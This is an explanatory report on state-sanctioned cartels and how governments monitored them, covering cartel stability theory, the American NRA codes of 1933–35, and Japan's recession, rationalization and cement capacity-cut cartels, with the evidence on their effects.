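# State-Sanctioned Cartels and Government Monitoring of Industry Agreements

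## What state-sanctioned cartels are and why governments allowed them

A cartel is an agreement among competing firms to limit competition, for example on price, output or capacity. Most cartels are illegal in most countries today, as the economists Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow note in their encyclopedia entry *Cartels*. The law was more tolerant before the Second World War, and for decades afterwards several governments still let chosen groups of competitors fix prices, divide production or close plants together, while officials tried to monitor them.

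A state-sanctioned cartel is a cartel of private firms that a government permits and may also supervise or enforce. Governments in countries with laws against restraints of competition (antitrust laws, in American usage) usually permit cartels through antitrust exemptions, which free defined kinds of agreements from those laws.

### Why members break an agreement that benefits them all

Firms that sell the same product earn the most combined profit when they act like a single monopolist, selling less and charging more. But once they agree to do this, each firm can earn more by cheating. Suppose ten cement makers can each produce at $8 a ton. They agree to charge $12, and each sells 100 tons for a profit of $400. One of them then secretly offers $11 to its rivals' customers and doubles its sales to 200 tons, which raises its profit to $600. The other nine lose about 11 tons each, and their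 profits fall to about $356 each. All ten have the same incentive, and if they all give in to it, the price falls back towards $8 and the profit disappears. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm does better by cheating, whatever the others do, but all of them end up worse off than if they had kept the agreement.

Firms meet in the market again and again, though, so a would-be cheat has to set a quick gain against the cartel profits it will lose later. Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, give the standard condition. Let Π be the whole cartel's profit in one period, n the number of equal members, and δ the weight, between 0 and 1, that a firm puts on profit one period later. A loyal member earns Π/n in every period. A cheat can at best take all of Π once, after which the agreement collapses. Loyalty pays if

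(Π/n) × (1 + δ + δ² + …) ≥ Π

which, for an agreement with no end date, reduces to δ ≥ 1 − 1/n. Two firms will hold together if each values next period's profit at half or more of this period's. Ten firms must value it at nine-tenths. A firm close to bankruptcy has little reason to care about next year, which makes a slump, the usual occasion for official permission, a hard time to hold members to a bargain.

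The condition also assumes that the other members notice the cheating at once. *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964), by the economist George Stigler, builds its account of cartels on the fact that members often do not, and treats policing an agreement as a problem of information. Stigler argued that enforcement consists basically of detecting significant departures from the agreed price, because once rivals know of a price cut they can match it and the cheat's gain disappears. Cheats make detection difficult by denying the cut, blaming a disobedient subordinate, or hiding the discount in another term of the deal. Buyers add to the difficulty by inventing low offers to see how sellers react.

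A firm can see that it is losing customers, but some customers leave even when no rival is cheating. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares this to a dice game. A player who expects to lose 15 rounds in 50 and loses 20 may blame bad luck, but if losses continue at that rate, to 40 in 100 and 400 in 1,000, the player will eventually conclude that the die is unfair. Stigler calculated how much cheating could go unnoticed because of this uncertainty. In his model, a seller suspects a rival only when it loses more customers than normal by a set margin. With two sellers, and buyers who return to their usual supplier 95 percent of the time, a cheat can add 6.9 percent to its sales unnoticed if there are 20 buyers, but only 1.5 percent if there are 400. Rivals are also likely to find out about discounts given to many small customers. If each discount has a 1 percent chance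 of being discovered, the chance that at least one in a hundred will be is 63 percent.

In the studies that Levenstein and Suslow reviewed, cartels lasted about five years on average, though many broke up within a year and some survived for decades. Many economists had taken from Stigler the lesson that cartels must soon fail. Cheating ended some cartels, but new competitors and disagreements over how to adjust the agreement when conditions changed were more frequent causes. The samples are not random, since prosecutors in effect chose some of them, but they show that firms can often solve the problem of detecting cheating, mainly by collecting information through joint sales agencies or regular reports to one another or to a third party, rather than by fighting price wars.

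Every cartel therefore has to agree on terms, detect and punish violations, and keep outsiders from undercutting it. Even agreeing on terms is difficult. Andrew Dick, a former official of the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division, writes in his Econlib encyclopedia entry that fixing only the price encourages members to compete on service, quality or new products instead, which leads the cartel to add more rules.

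### What a government can add, and what it can ask for in return

A government that stops prosecuting a cartel helps it considerably, even if no official inspects anything, because cheating becomes easier to detect. Stigler thought the best protection against secret price cuts was to give each firm a quota, meaning a share of output or capacity, inspect what it produced, and make firms that exceeded their quotas compensate those that fell short. Legal cartels used this method widely. It is dangerous for an illegal cartel because the payments and output records are evidence.

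Officials can also supply the information themselves, sometimes without meaning to help a cartel. In the early 1990s, the Danish Competition Council began collecting and publishing the prices that sellers of ready-mix concrete actually charged. According to Dick's Econlib entry, customers then paid 15 to 20 percent more because sellers could more easily see who was undercutting whom.

Legal penalties matter because firms lose money when they punish cheating themselves. If nine cement makers start a price war to discipline the tenth, all ten lose money, so the tenth may reasonably doubt that they will do it. *An Anatomy of a Cartel* (Taylor and Klein, 2008) cites studies of early twentieth-century American cartels in sugar and bromine, whose members rarely answered cheating with massive retaliation and instead made small matching price cuts or renegotiated. If breaking the agreement is an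 offence, rivals need only report it. The threat then works only if firms expect the government to act, and this expectation is central to the paper's formal model of compliance.

A government can go further and set up a compulsory cartel, ordering firms to join or forbidding them to leave. Compulsion addresses the problem of firms outside the cartel, which better bookkeeping among members cannot solve.

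Governments have set various conditions for allowing cartels. American industries that drew up codes in 1933 had to include higher wages, on the theory that better-paid workers would buy more and so restore production and, eventually, employment. Elsewhere, firms had to plan cuts in capacity or costs, or promise to use the agreement only in export markets. Such conditions can weaken the agreement. A firm that must raise both wages and prices can cheat by paying less or charging less than agreed, and Americans in the 1930s called both practices "chiseling."

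### Secret, permitted, enforced and state-run cartels

People use the word "cartel" for arrangements that differ a great deal in who decides and who punishes.

| Kind of cartel | Who sets the terms | Position of the law | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | The firms | Forbids the agreement | The vitamin producers of the 1990s, who fixed prices, rigged bids and set sales quotas |
| Permitted private | The firms, within limits set by law or by officials | Exempts the agreement; members mostly police one another | US firms that jointly set prices for foreign buyers |
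| State-enforced | Usually the firms, with official approval | Makes the terms binding and punishes violators; may compel membership | The American industry codes of 1933–35 |
| State-run | One government, or several together | Replaces private agreement with official decisions | Marketing boards that set price floors or production ceilings for crops |

In this report, state-sanctioned cartels are those that governments permit or enforce. *International Cartel Enforcement* (Evenett, Levenstein and Suslow, 2001) instead divides international cartels into illegal private cartels, private export cartels and state-run export cartels. It separates the state-run group because political aims as well as profit shape how those cartels behave. It also treats the incentive to sell above quota or below the agreed price as a source of instability in all cartels. Official approval does not remove that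 incentive, although it can change the odds that a cheating member is caught.

A firm that cheats on a cartel risks retaliation from its rivals if the government only permits the cartel, and a fine or worse if the government enforces it. Japan's administrative guidance falls between permission and enforcement. It is informal advice or instruction from a ministry, and a firm may have good reasons to obey it even though it is not legally binding.

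### The reasons governments gave

Officials and industrialists usually justified cartels by pointing to "ruinous" competition in slumps. A steelworks has high fixed costs, so when demand collapses its owner loses less by selling at any price above running costs than by stopping production. Prices can then stay below full cost for years, and sound firms may fail along with weak ones. Supporters of the American codes also blamed cut-throat competition for the Depression. Donald Richberg, the general counsel of the agency that ran the codes, argued that "individual self-protection must give way to an orderly common effort".

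The idea that recessions produce cartels dates back to at least 1883, when Kleinwächter, in the first publication on cartels, called them "children of need". Harm Schröter recalls the phrase in his foreword to *Regulating Competition* (edited by Fellman and Shanahan, 2016) and adds that scholars have rarely tested the claim with numbers. Evidence from Evenett and colleagues on a later period supports it only partly. They found that international cartels of the 1990s often formed after prices had fallen, but the falls did not generally follow the business cycle, and evidence from the industries pointed to growing competition and the merging of national markets. This is a reason for caution about the official argument, because firms asking for protection will describe falling prices as ruinous whether demand has collapsed or better or cheaper competitors have arrived.

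Slumps can also leave an industry with plants it will never need again. In open competition, each owner waits for others to close, and the first to give up may not be the least efficient. Under a joint plan, firms can choose which plants to shut, and the surviving firms can compensate the owners who leave. But the same agreement may also keep prices up, which gives firms less reason to close plants.

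Export cartels were justified as a way to give firms bargaining power abroad. Congress exempted them from antitrust law in 1918 on the argument that American firms needed to act together to compete in foreign markets. The customers who might pay more were foreign, which removed the most obvious domestic objection. Fellman and Shanahan suggest that the American exemption also helps explain why smaller economies tolerated cartels of their own.

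Some governments wanted only to find out what firms had agreed before deciding whether to object. Norway began a public register of restrictive agreements in 1920. At the start of the 1930s, the Inter-Parliamentary Union, an association of national legislators, backed control through publicity, in which firms would report their agreements to the authorities, who would make them public.

Critics object that cartels make consumers pay more. The entry *Cartels* cites a survey by Connor and Lande that puts the median overcharge at about 25 percent. Defenders reply that stable prices let firms invest and modernize. The same entry reports that investment tends to be higher under cartels that don't explicitly limit new capacity, but that researchers have found no consistent effect on productivity or innovation. Adam Smith's eighteenth-century objection applies even more directly to state sanction.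 He accepted that no tolerable law could stop people in the same trade from meeting, but thought the law should do nothing to help them meet, let alone require them to.

Competition authorities now mostly agree with Smith. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, ranks cartels as the most serious violations of competition law. Even so, the argument for exceptions in a slump keeps returning. Competition Policy International's *Crisis Cartels* mentions a recent case among Greek fish farmers. The OECD held a debate on the subject in February 2011, with written submissions from more than twenty governments, and published it as *Crisis Cartels*. The American submission, the US Department of Justice's *Crisis Cartels* (2011), states plainly that US antitrust law gives cartels no special treatment in a downturn, partly because of lessons from the Great Depression.

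### Four national cases and one question

The existence of a cartel, or of an office to supervise it, does not show that official monitoring changed what firms did. Levenstein and Suslow note that some cartels existed on paper for years with little sustained effect on prices. Monitoring can help a cartel by holding members to their agreement, or protect everyone else by holding the cartel to the limits the government set. The question of when monitoring changes firms' behavior has come up again with the government-backed agreements that AI developers proposed in 2026, but the evidence comes mainly from four older cases.

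The Webb-Pomerene Act of 1918 let American firms form export associations to act jointly in foreign sales. In 1982 Congress added a second option, the certificate of review, through which the government gives specified joint export conduct limited antitrust protection in advance.

Germany had long regarded cartels as useful to industry, and an ordinance of 1923 placed them under state supervision without banning them. After 1933 the Nazi government turned to compulsory cartels, and in 1936 it required registration by law.

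**United States, domestic industry, 1933–35.** Congress passed the National Industrial Recovery Act (NIRA) on June 16, 1933, and a new agency, the National Recovery Administration (NRA), administered it. Under the act, industries wrote codes of fair competition, which set rules on wages, hours and trade practices and became law when the president signed them. Taylor and Klein count 765 codes, including supplements. The Supreme Court struck down the code system in May 1935.

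**Japan, from 1953.** Japan adopted a strict antimonopoly law in 1947 under the American occupation. In 1953, after the occupation ended, parliament amended the law to allow two kinds of cartel. Recession cartels were temporary agreements for industries hit by a severe fall in demand. Rationalization cartels were meant to cut costs, standardize products or reorganize capacity. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), which oversaw most manufacturing, also steered firms outside these legal forms through administrative guidance.

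## How Japan approved recession and rationalization cartels

Article 4 of Japan's Antimonopoly Act of 1947 forbade competitors, with minor exceptions, to agree on prices, output, technology, customers or new equipment, so officials could at first approve almost no cartels. American occupation staff had helped to write the Act, and Japanese industrialists resented it. After a severe recession in 1952, the amendment of 1953 repealed Article 4 and added exemptions for recession cartels (Article 24-3), which lawyers more often call depression cartels, and rationalization cartels (Article 24-4). *Cartel and Concentration Trend in Japan* (Iyori, 1973) traces both exemptions to a West German government bill of 1951.

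Other cartels stayed illegal in principle, but the Act's definition covered only restraints "contrary to the public interest." *The Antimonopoly Law of Japan and Its Enforcement* (Ariga and Rieke, 1964) describes two readings of that phrase. Under the narrow reading, any loss of competition harms the public. Under the broad reading, officials should weigh the national interest as a whole, so a cartel could be harmless and perhaps need no permission.

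### What firms had to prove

Producers of a particular product applied to the Japan Fair Trade Commission (JFTC) for approval, either directly or through their trade association. The prime minister appointed the JFTC's chairman and four members with parliament's consent, and could dismiss them only on grounds listed in the Act. Before the war, Japan had no agency independent of its ministries. In 1964, according to Ariga and Rieke, the JFTC employed 266 people, including typists, to enforce the whole Act.

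*Fair Trade Commission vs. MITI* (Yoshikawa 1983) sets out the tests for a recession cartel. The product's price had to be below its average cost, most of the producers had to be at risk of going out of business, and they had to be unable to save themselves by cutting costs. Recession cartels usually followed weak demand, which counted toward the tests through its effect on prices and producers' survival.

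The first test fits the old argument about "ruinous" competition because average cost includes the cost of plant, but the test cannot distinguish a slump from overbuilding by the industry. To apply it, the JFTC also needed cost figures, which the applicants were best placed to supply.

Producers could form a rationalization cartel even without a slump, if the agreement was especially necessary to improve quality, technology or efficiency. They could agree to limit the technologies they used or the types of product they made, to share certain facilities, or to jointly buy by-products and waste.

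Each approval had an end date, and firms that wanted more time had to renew it. Iyori lists 39 recession cartels up to the beginning of 1973, and 30 of them lasted a year or less. One, formed by eight makers of mashed potato flakes, lasted five months. The longest, in flax and ramie yarn, lasted five and a half years and was renewed five times. All 39 limited production, sales or the use of equipment, but only four fixed prices. Rationalization cartels could last much longer. One formed by eight buyers of scrap for blast furnaces ran from April 1955 to September 1972, with 13 renewals. Fixed terms meant that the JFTC didn't have to notice when a cartel was no longer justified in order for it to end, but they protected customers only if each renewal involved a real review.

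### Easier routes through the ministries

Most Japanese cartels did not have to meet these tests because other laws exempted them. Iyori listed about 40 such laws in 1973, and Yoshikawa, who calls them "bypass statutes," still counted 28 about a decade later. MITI had pushed for many of them because it feared the JFTC would read Articles 24-3 and 24-4 strictly. Under most of these laws, firms dealt with the ministry in charge of their industry, which often only had to consult or notify the JFTC.

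| Legal route | Purpose or condition | Who decided | Could the state restrict outsiders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recession cartel, Antimonopoly Act | Price below average cost, producers in danger, no way out through cost-cutting | JFTC | No |
| Rationalization cartel, Antimonopoly Act | Especially necessary for better technology, quality or efficiency | JFTC | No |
| Small and medium firms, 1957 law | To prevent "excessive competition" | Ministry in charge, after consulting the JFTC | Yes |
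| Exporters, 1952 law | To coordinate foreign sales | Exporters notified the government | Yes |
| Certain textile industries, 1967 law | To restrict equipment | Ministry, which could itself advise firms to form a cartel | Yes |

Firms that stayed out of a JFTC-approved recession cartel could still take its customers. Under the small-firm law, which generally covered manufacturers with fewer than 300 workers or no more than ¥50 million in capital, the government could restrict outside firms too.

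Japan had virtually no cartels under exempting laws in March 1952 and 1,079 in 1966, the peak, but firms made little use of the recession exemption. By Iyori's dates, only 16 recession cartels were in force at the end of March 1966, less than 2 percent of the total. His fullest breakdown is for March 1972, when the total had fallen to 976. Small and medium firms had 776 of these, a number recently raised by a textile agreement with the United States, and exporters had 177. All other kinds together accounted for 23. Many cartels were long-standing. All 123 cartels under a law for barbers, laundries, amusement centers and similar trades were more than five years old, as were 334 of the 604 under the main small-firm law.

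Yoshikawa gives a more striking comparison for 1953 to March 1982, with 19,762 cartels under the bypass statutes and 265 under the Antimonopoly Act itself. These totals probably count a cartel again for each year it stayed in force, because Iyori lists far fewer separate agreements under the Act, and a system with about a thousand cartels at a time, many of them old, could hardly have produced nearly 20,000 new ones. The ratio of about 75 to 1 still suggests that firms preferred the bypass statutes.

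Counts of legal cartels also miss the informal ones. Iyori reports that ministries "recommended" 33 production cutbacks without any specific law in 1958 and one in 1965, the year of a public dispute over steel. Over the same period, recession cartels rose from 6 to 18. Some of that increase therefore came from firms replacing informal arrangements with legal ones, which at least put the terms before the JFTC.

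By the 1990s the government wanted to abolish most of these exemptions. The JFTC (1999) announced that a bill to repeal both the recession and the rationalization exemptions had gone to parliament on February 16 of that year. Japanese Law Translation's English text of the current *Act on Prohibition of Private Monopolization and Maintenance of Fair Trade* (1947) contains neither exemption, and its chapter on exemptions ends at Article 23. Small firms' cooperatives kept their exemption, and some of them still fix prices and quotas.

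### Limiting output and removing capacity

A recession cartel normally limited output for some months without scrapping any plants. This suited a temporary fall in demand, because firms could return to full production when orders recovered, but it also made the agreement hard to police. In the cement industry, for example, a kiln (the furnace that turns limestone into clinker, the raw form of cement) runs day and night between maintenance stops, and its operators adjust output by changing what they feed into it. An inspector who finds the kiln hot learns little about how much it is making, so somebody has to check production or shipments every month.

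Small firms in Japan still sell ready-mixed concrete through cooperatives that operate as legal cartels. *The Impact of Cartels on Productivity* (Imahie, Nishida and colleagues, 2026) reports that these cooperatives typically allocate orders at weekly or fortnightly meetings and often install equipment at members' plants to track shipments. They cannot impose formal penalties by contract, so they usually settle breaches by negotiation.

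Scrapping capacity is easier to verify. An inspector needs to confirm only once that a firm has dismantled a kiln, because the firm can't secretly restart it. Officials can also count the machines that remain, as they did when they registered cotton spindles. But these checks don't measure how heavily the remaining plants are used, and if the forecast of demand was wrong, the cut is expensive to reverse.

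Japanese cartels widely restricted both equipment and quantities. Iyori cites a JFTC survey of March 1963 that covered the legal cartels and the more important recommended cutbacks. Excluding agreements on export goods, the survey found 158 restrictions on equipment, 119 on quantities and only 10 on prices. Prices were the hardest term to check, for the reasons Stigler gave, but firms that restrict supply also have little need to fix prices.

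### The cement cuts of 1985–91

The Japanese cement industry tried both methods within a few years. Demand for cement fell after the 1973 oil crisis, but capacity stayed level or rose slowly until 1985, and kilns ran at less than 70 percent of capacity. The JFTC approved three recession cartels, which ran from November 1975 to January 1976, June to December 1977, and August to December 1983. Okazaki, Onishi and Wakamori (2018), in *Excess Capacity and Effectiveness of Policy Interventions*, find that each cartel raised the price of cement temporarily but that none led firms to scrap kilns.

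In August 1983, the month the third cartel began, the industry also applied to MITI for a plan to remove capacity. According to an earlier version of the paper by Okazaki and colleagues, MITI approved the application in April 1984, published a basic plan that August and negotiated each firm's allotment. On January 31, 1985, it instructed the firms to form a cartel. The plan was to scrap 30 million of 129 million tons of annual capacity, though 25 million of those 30 million tons were already idle.

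Chichibu Cement had to give up 46.5 percent of its capacity, Ube Kosan 3.3 percent and Hachinohe Cement nothing. To offset these unequal cuts, the 22 firms that signed the agreement on February 1 arranged side-payments, so that firms that kept their kilns helped to pay those that gave them up. A firm received ¥50 for each ton of annual capacity that it scrapped in idle kilns and ¥100 for each ton in working ones, or about ¥1.75 billion for the whole plan. Each firm's contribution depended on the average of its share of production in 1981–84 and its expected share of the capacity left after the cuts. A firm with 10 percent of past production and 14 percent of the remaining capacity would pay 12 percent of the total. The agreement also provided for reports, audits and charges for any firm that scrapped too little.

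Under the first plan, firms had to scrap all the capacity marked for scrapping except six working kilns by the end of March 1985, and those six within another year. They finished on schedule. The yen then rose sharply, exports fell and imports grew. In December 1988, MITI authorized a second plan to remove a further 10.7 million of 98 million tons of capacity, all of it in use, which the firms completed by March 1991.

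The timing suggests that coordination sped up closure, since capacity that had not shrunk in twelve years of weak demand fell by almost a quarter in fourteen months. Okazaki and colleagues also found signs that owners waited for one another to close. In their data for the years after 1986, a firm tended to scrap less when its rivals had recently scrapped more. Extra capacity did not lower a plant's running costs, so firms had no obvious technical reason to keep it. But Okazaki and colleagues did not estimate how fast firms would have closed kilns without the plan, which they acknowledge would require a model of how firms decide when to close. Most of the first cut was idle plant, so removing it reduced actual supply very little.

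The evidence that prices did not rise is mixed in quality. The national price of cement jumped visibly during the three recession cartels, and no similar jump appears during the capacity cuts. Okazaki and colleagues then tested whether firms' markups (the gap between price and marginal cost, as a share of the price) increased. They could not observe marginal cost, so they estimated how strongly demand responds to price in eight regions, using the price of gypsum to separate supply from demand, and assumed that each firm chose its output independently. This gives

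markup = (1/ε) × (q/Q)

where ε is the percentage fall in demand when the price rises by 1 percent, q is the firm's output and Q is total output in the region. In their more plausible specifications ε was 0.83 or 1.11, average markups were 31 or 23 percent, and neither plan changed them by a statistically significant amount.

That test would have missed a joint cut in output if all the firms in a region had cut by the same proportion and pushed up the price together. With ε held constant, a firm's calculated markup can change only if its share of regional output changes, and equal proportional cuts would have left every share the same. A second version of the test assumes that firms held output 5 percent below the independent level throughout the period, but it still cannot detect a change in restraint during the years of the plans.

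Output data for the surviving plants are more useful. During the second plan, utilization rose by roughly 6 to 15 percentage points, depending on the specification, to nearly 100 percent. Firms had closed working kilns and made up the output elsewhere, which would explain why prices stayed stable. Some of the rise in utilization must have come from Japan's asset-price boom, which revived demand for cement. Imports also grew and may have held prices down. By 1991 the industry was short of capacity, and in May MITI released the firms from their obligations, whereas a recession cartel that misjudged demand could simply have lapsed.

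Okazaki and colleagues also asked whether the firms closed the right plants. From 1970 to 1995, firms were more likely to scrap capacity at unproductive plants. The researchers found no statistically significant change in this pattern during the two plans, but their estimates for those years are imprecise. When they measured productivity by output per worker, the estimated change in 1985–86 was large enough to almost cancel the usual preference for closing weak plants, but too uncertain to distinguish from no change.

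Cement was easy to plan for because the product was uniform, the technology was well understood and plant records were detailed. Okazaki and colleagues cite a less successful case from the United States, where the government gave Aloha and Hawaiian Airlines an exemption to coordinate capacity after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Kamita found that fares stayed high during the exemption and for another two and a half years, until a new competitor arrived.

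### Markups and the recovery of the 1930s

Japan had sanctioned cartels on a larger scale before the war. Under the Major Industries Control Law of 1931, if more than two-thirds of a cartel's members petitioned, the government could order all firms in the industry, including non-members, to obey the cartel's terms. The law eventually covered more than 20 industries. *The Japanese Depression in the Interwar Period* (Saijo 2008) estimates that rising markups explain about 60 to 70 percent of the slowness of Japan's recovery in the 1930s.

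Saijo started from a standard model of economic growth and asked how output should have developed given the improvement in productivity. For 1934 the model put output 5.4 percent above its long-run trend, but actual output was 8.7 percent below. To see how much of this gap came from markups, he inferred them from labor's share of output. In a competitive industry, that share should equal labor's contribution to production, which the model fixes at 0.645. If firms pay workers less than this, the model treats the difference as a markup:

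markup = 0.645 / labor's share of output

The markup is the ratio of price to cost, so a share of 0.60 gives 1.08 and a share of 0.50 gives 1.29. Saijo applied this to manufacturing and mining, assumed that markups elsewhere had not changed, and ran the model again without the increase. In that run, output in 1934 was 0.3 percent above trend, which closes 9.0 points of the 14.1-point gap, or 64 percent. The same calculation gives about 73 percent for 1935 and 70 percent for 1936.

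The method calculates how much output an economy would lose if market power caused the entire fall in labor's share, but it cannot establish that market power did. Wages may also lag behind productivity because workers have little bargaining power or because many people are looking for factory jobs, and either would appear in the formula as a higher markup. The method also does not isolate the effect of the 1931 law. Saijo's own count of major cartels rises from 15 in 1921 to 42 in 1929 and 86 in 1931, so firms had formed many of them before the government had the power to enforce them.

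He has separate evidence that the cartels raised profits. An earlier study by Tominaga compared 18 cartelized industries with 61 others and found higher profits in the cartelized ones throughout, but the difference became statistically significant only in 1933–36, after the law was in force. By 1936, the prices of cartel goods had risen 12 percent relative to those of industrial goods in general. Sanctioned cartels therefore probably contributed to the weak recovery, though the figure of 60 to 70 percent depends on the model.

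The cement study follows individual plants through a policy with known dates, but it covers one industry and has no comparison group of similar firms outside the plan. Its findings do not contradict Saijo's, because the two policies did different things. The 1931 law let the government enforce limits on prices and output, whereas the cement plans closed plants but let firms run the rest at full capacity. The cement industry's recession cartels, which raised prices without closing plants, are more like the 1930s policy.

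Unlike those two studies, Imahie and colleagues compare similar markets with and without a cartel, using 34 local markets for ready-mixed concrete on the northern island of Hokkaido. From 1993 to 2004, an industry yearbook printed each cooperative's own assessment of whether its joint sales were working. The researchers matched these reports to census records for every plant and compared changes in markets where a cartel collapsed with changes in markets where none did. Productivity rose by 14 to 19 percent on average after a collapse, mostly because existing plants improved, and the weakest plants improved the most. The researchers found no significant change when a cartel formed. Cartels do not collapse at random, and falling demand might push plants to economize even without a collapse. However, the result remained when the researchers matched similar markets and tried other corrections.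 These were quota cartels of small local firms, the kind that Japan permitted most often and for the longest time.

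## What firms had to report and what reporting changed

Officials who supervise a cartel and members who want it to hold both need to know what each firm charges, makes and owns. In the main sanctioned cartels, they used three kinds of records: the prices and sales figures that American firms filed under the NRA codes, registers of machines such as Japan's cotton spindles, and public registers of the agreements.

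### Prices and returns under the NRA codes

American competitors had exchanged price lists for two decades before the codes. In *Price Reporting by Trade Associations*, a speech published by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Kern (1955) credits the first plan for doing so to A. J. Eddy, a Chicago attorney who drew it up in 1911. The government had just sued U.S. Steel, and manufacturers who had restrained competition directly were tiring of that method.

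More than 400 of the 765 NRA codes made open-price filing a legal duty, and Taylor and Klein describe it as the most common provision. A firm had to file its prices with the code authority, the body that administered the code, and give notice before changing them. The code authority usually came from the industry itself. Steel, coal, newsprint and lead all had this rule. Both competitors and customers could read the filed prices.

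In the earlier example of ten cement makers, one maker raised its profit from $400 to $600 by secretly cutting its price from $12 to $11. If it has to file the new price five days ahead, the other nine file $11 too, all ten prices take effect together, and no customer has a reason to switch. If total demand hardly changes, the maker still sells 100 tons but earns $300, which is $100 less than it earned at $12, and it could have worked this out before filing.

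This deterrent fails if customers don't actually pay the filed price. The maker can file $12, invoice $12 and give back a dollar a ton in another form, such as free delivery, longer credit or a better grade of cement at the ordinary price. It then earns $600 again until its rivals find out. Some codes tried to block such concessions one at a time. Boot and shoe makers, for instance, had to charge more for anything that raised their costs, such as special boxes or labels. A 1937 government study counted about 130 categories of trade-practice rules in the codes, far more than an agreement on price alone would need.

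Quantity reports offered another way to detect secret rebates. The hosiery code required weekly reports of shipments and monthly reports of production, costs, shipments, stocks, changes in equipment, and wages and hours. If a cement maker doubles its shipments by giving a secret discount, anyone who can see each firm's reports will detect the discount much faster than a rival who sees only its own lost sales.

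The monthly figures also had to agree with one another, because

closing stock = opening stock + production − shipments

A mill that hid 1,000 pairs of stockings from its shipping report had to understate its production by 1,000 pairs or claim stock it no longer had. An inspector could expose a false stock claim by counting. Understated production was harder to prove, but it might seem inconsistent with the hours of work the mill reported. Such detailed returns were also sensitive, because the executives who policed a code generally worked for firms in the same industry.

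Violating a code was a crime punishable by a fine of up to $500, up to six months in jail, or both, and each day counted as a new offense. At the common minimum wage of 40 cents an hour, $500 would have paid for 1,250 hours of labor. The penalty covered code violations in general, so it presumably applied to false returns as well as hidden discounts. But an investigation normally began only after somebody complained in writing to an NRA office, so a false return was risky mainly if a rival or an employee noticed it.

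Some rules could be enforced with almost no reporting by firms. The steel code forbade members to start building new blast furnaces, open hearths or Bessemer capacity, and this was easy to check because no firm can build a blast furnace in secret. But the fishing tackle code forbade sales below the "reasonable cost of production and distribution," and enforcing that required getting the seller's cost figures and deciding how to calculate them.

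### Whether filing raised margins or cut output

Economists disagree about whether the codes helped firms collude. In *The Impact of the National Industrial Recovery Act on Cartel Formation*, Alexander (1994) used census data to look for a critical level of concentration, meaning the share of an industry that its largest firms must hold before collusion earns more than it costs to organize. She found a critical level of 60 percent in 1933, none in 1935, and one of 38 percent in 1937. She argues that the codes temporarily lowered the costs of forming and maintaining cartels in unconcentrated industries, as concentration does in other industries.

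Krepps (1997), in *Another Look At The Impact Of The National Industrial Recovery Act*, disputed this. The shift disappeared when he used the same set of industries throughout. He also compared industries with and without codes, and found that the codes had no apparent effect on price-cost margins. He argued that this was because many of the trade-practice rules were unenforceable. Only the easily enforceable rules seem to have changed the relation between an industry's structure and its margins, and they did so in the years after the Act ended.

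Taylor and Klein consider open-price filing the enforceable rule that mattered. They report that Krepps found industries whose codes included it were much more successful at raising margins than industries whose codes did not. But Krepps places the effect after the Act ended, so his results are weak evidence that filing raised margins while the codes were law. Firms may have learned to watch one another's prices under the codes and continued afterwards. That would fit the timing, but Krepps's comparison does not test it.

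Margins may also be a poor measure of collusion. *Did the National Industrial Recovery Act Foster Collusion?* (2014) used census records of individual macaroni plants and found no change in price-cost margins after the Act passed. But it did find three signs of collusion: prices responded less to costs, differed less from one another and persisted for longer. The codes also raised wages, so firms could raise prices together and still have the same margins.

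Taylor (2007), in *Cartel Code Attributes and Cartel Performance*, followed 66 industries month by month and found that output grew significantly more slowly under the codes, especially in industries with more complex ones. Industries reduced output most when their codes limited new capacity, set production quotas or required firms to file data with a central board. But the filing rules helped reduce output only in the early months, before a wave of cartel breakdowns in spring 1934.

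Taylor and Klein estimated the codes' overall effect from monthly data on 66 industries between 1927 and 1937. After allowing for the money supply, government spending and each industry's capacity use, they found that output growth was about 0.6 percentage points a month lower while a code was in force, which amounts to about 11 percent less output over 18 months. The estimate is fragile, because it changed sign when they added a measure of how many newspaper advertisements displayed the Blue Eagle, the NRA's emblem of compliance. They also did not separate codes that required filing from codes that did not.

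Both output studies are open to selection bias because industries largely chose their own rules. An industry that could agree on quotas and on filing returns centrally was probably well organized already. Schuldt and Taylor (2018), in *Cartel Attributes and Cartel Performance*, found that industries with trade associations that predated the codes colluded more successfully, so some of the apparent effect of filing may be due to the associations. Higher wages could also have reduced output without any collusion.

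Taylor's result on timing is harder to explain this way, since well-organized industries did not suddenly lose their associations in spring 1934. The codes still required firms to file, but the requirement was no longer associated with lower output. The most likely reason is that information deters cheating only while firms expect somebody to act on it. Once they see violations go unpunished, good data may even speed up the collapse, because every member can see how many others are cheating.

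### Registering machines

Japanese officials tried to control cotton spinning partly through its spindles, the rotating rods that twist and wind yarn, because machines are easier to check than prices. *Policy transfer and its limits*, Ohata and Kurosawa's history of authorized cartels in Japan, dates the first postwar one to February 1952, when MITI led production cuts in cotton spinning and chemical fibers without any exemption in the Antimonopoly Act. A law on textile equipment followed in 1956, its replacement in 1964, and another law for spinning in 1967.

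Officials who count spindles learn only one of the three things that determine how much yarn a mill makes:

output = working spindles × hours × yarn per spindle-hour

Suppose a mill runs 100,000 spindles for 16 hours a day, and officials order it to stop a fifth of them. If it runs the remaining 80,000 for 20 hours, it makes as much yarn as before and its register entry is accurate. To prevent this, officials would also have to check working hours or electricity use, and they would still miss any improvement in the machines.

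A register also misses mills that never enter it. If the limits raise the price of yarn, an unregistered mill gains the most, because it sells at the higher price while running all its machines. Lawmakers evidently expected this problem in many industries, since about half of the Japanese laws that exempted cartels outside the Antimonopoly Act let the government control firms that had not joined. These powers could help only if officials knew where the outside mills were and could act against them.

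The extent of MITI's power is disputed. Ohata and Kurosawa conclude that the ministry could easily enforce its informal guidelines because it had the authority to allocate scarce foreign exchange. The threat to withhold it was serious for a spinner of imported cotton. MITI lost this power as Japan opened its trade in the 1960s, and in 1964 it agreed with the JFTC that recession and rationalization cartels would basically replace informal ones.

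Miwa and Ramseyer (2002), in *Capitalist Politicians, Socialist Bureaucrats?*, reject the wider picture of powerful ministries. They assume that few firms will follow an unprofitable instruction unless a ministry can subsidize or punish them enough, and they argue that Japanese ministries could rarely do either. In their view, voters preferred politicians who left markets alone, and those politicians gave officials little power over production or investment. Their argument covers Japanese industry in general, so it does not show that the threat was empty in cotton. But it does mean that the existence of a register, even an accurate one, is poor evidence that mills made less yarn.

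### Public registers of agreements

Norway's register of 1920, and the later ones in Japan, Finland and Austria, recorded which firms belonged to a cartel and what they had agreed, but not whether they kept to the agreement.

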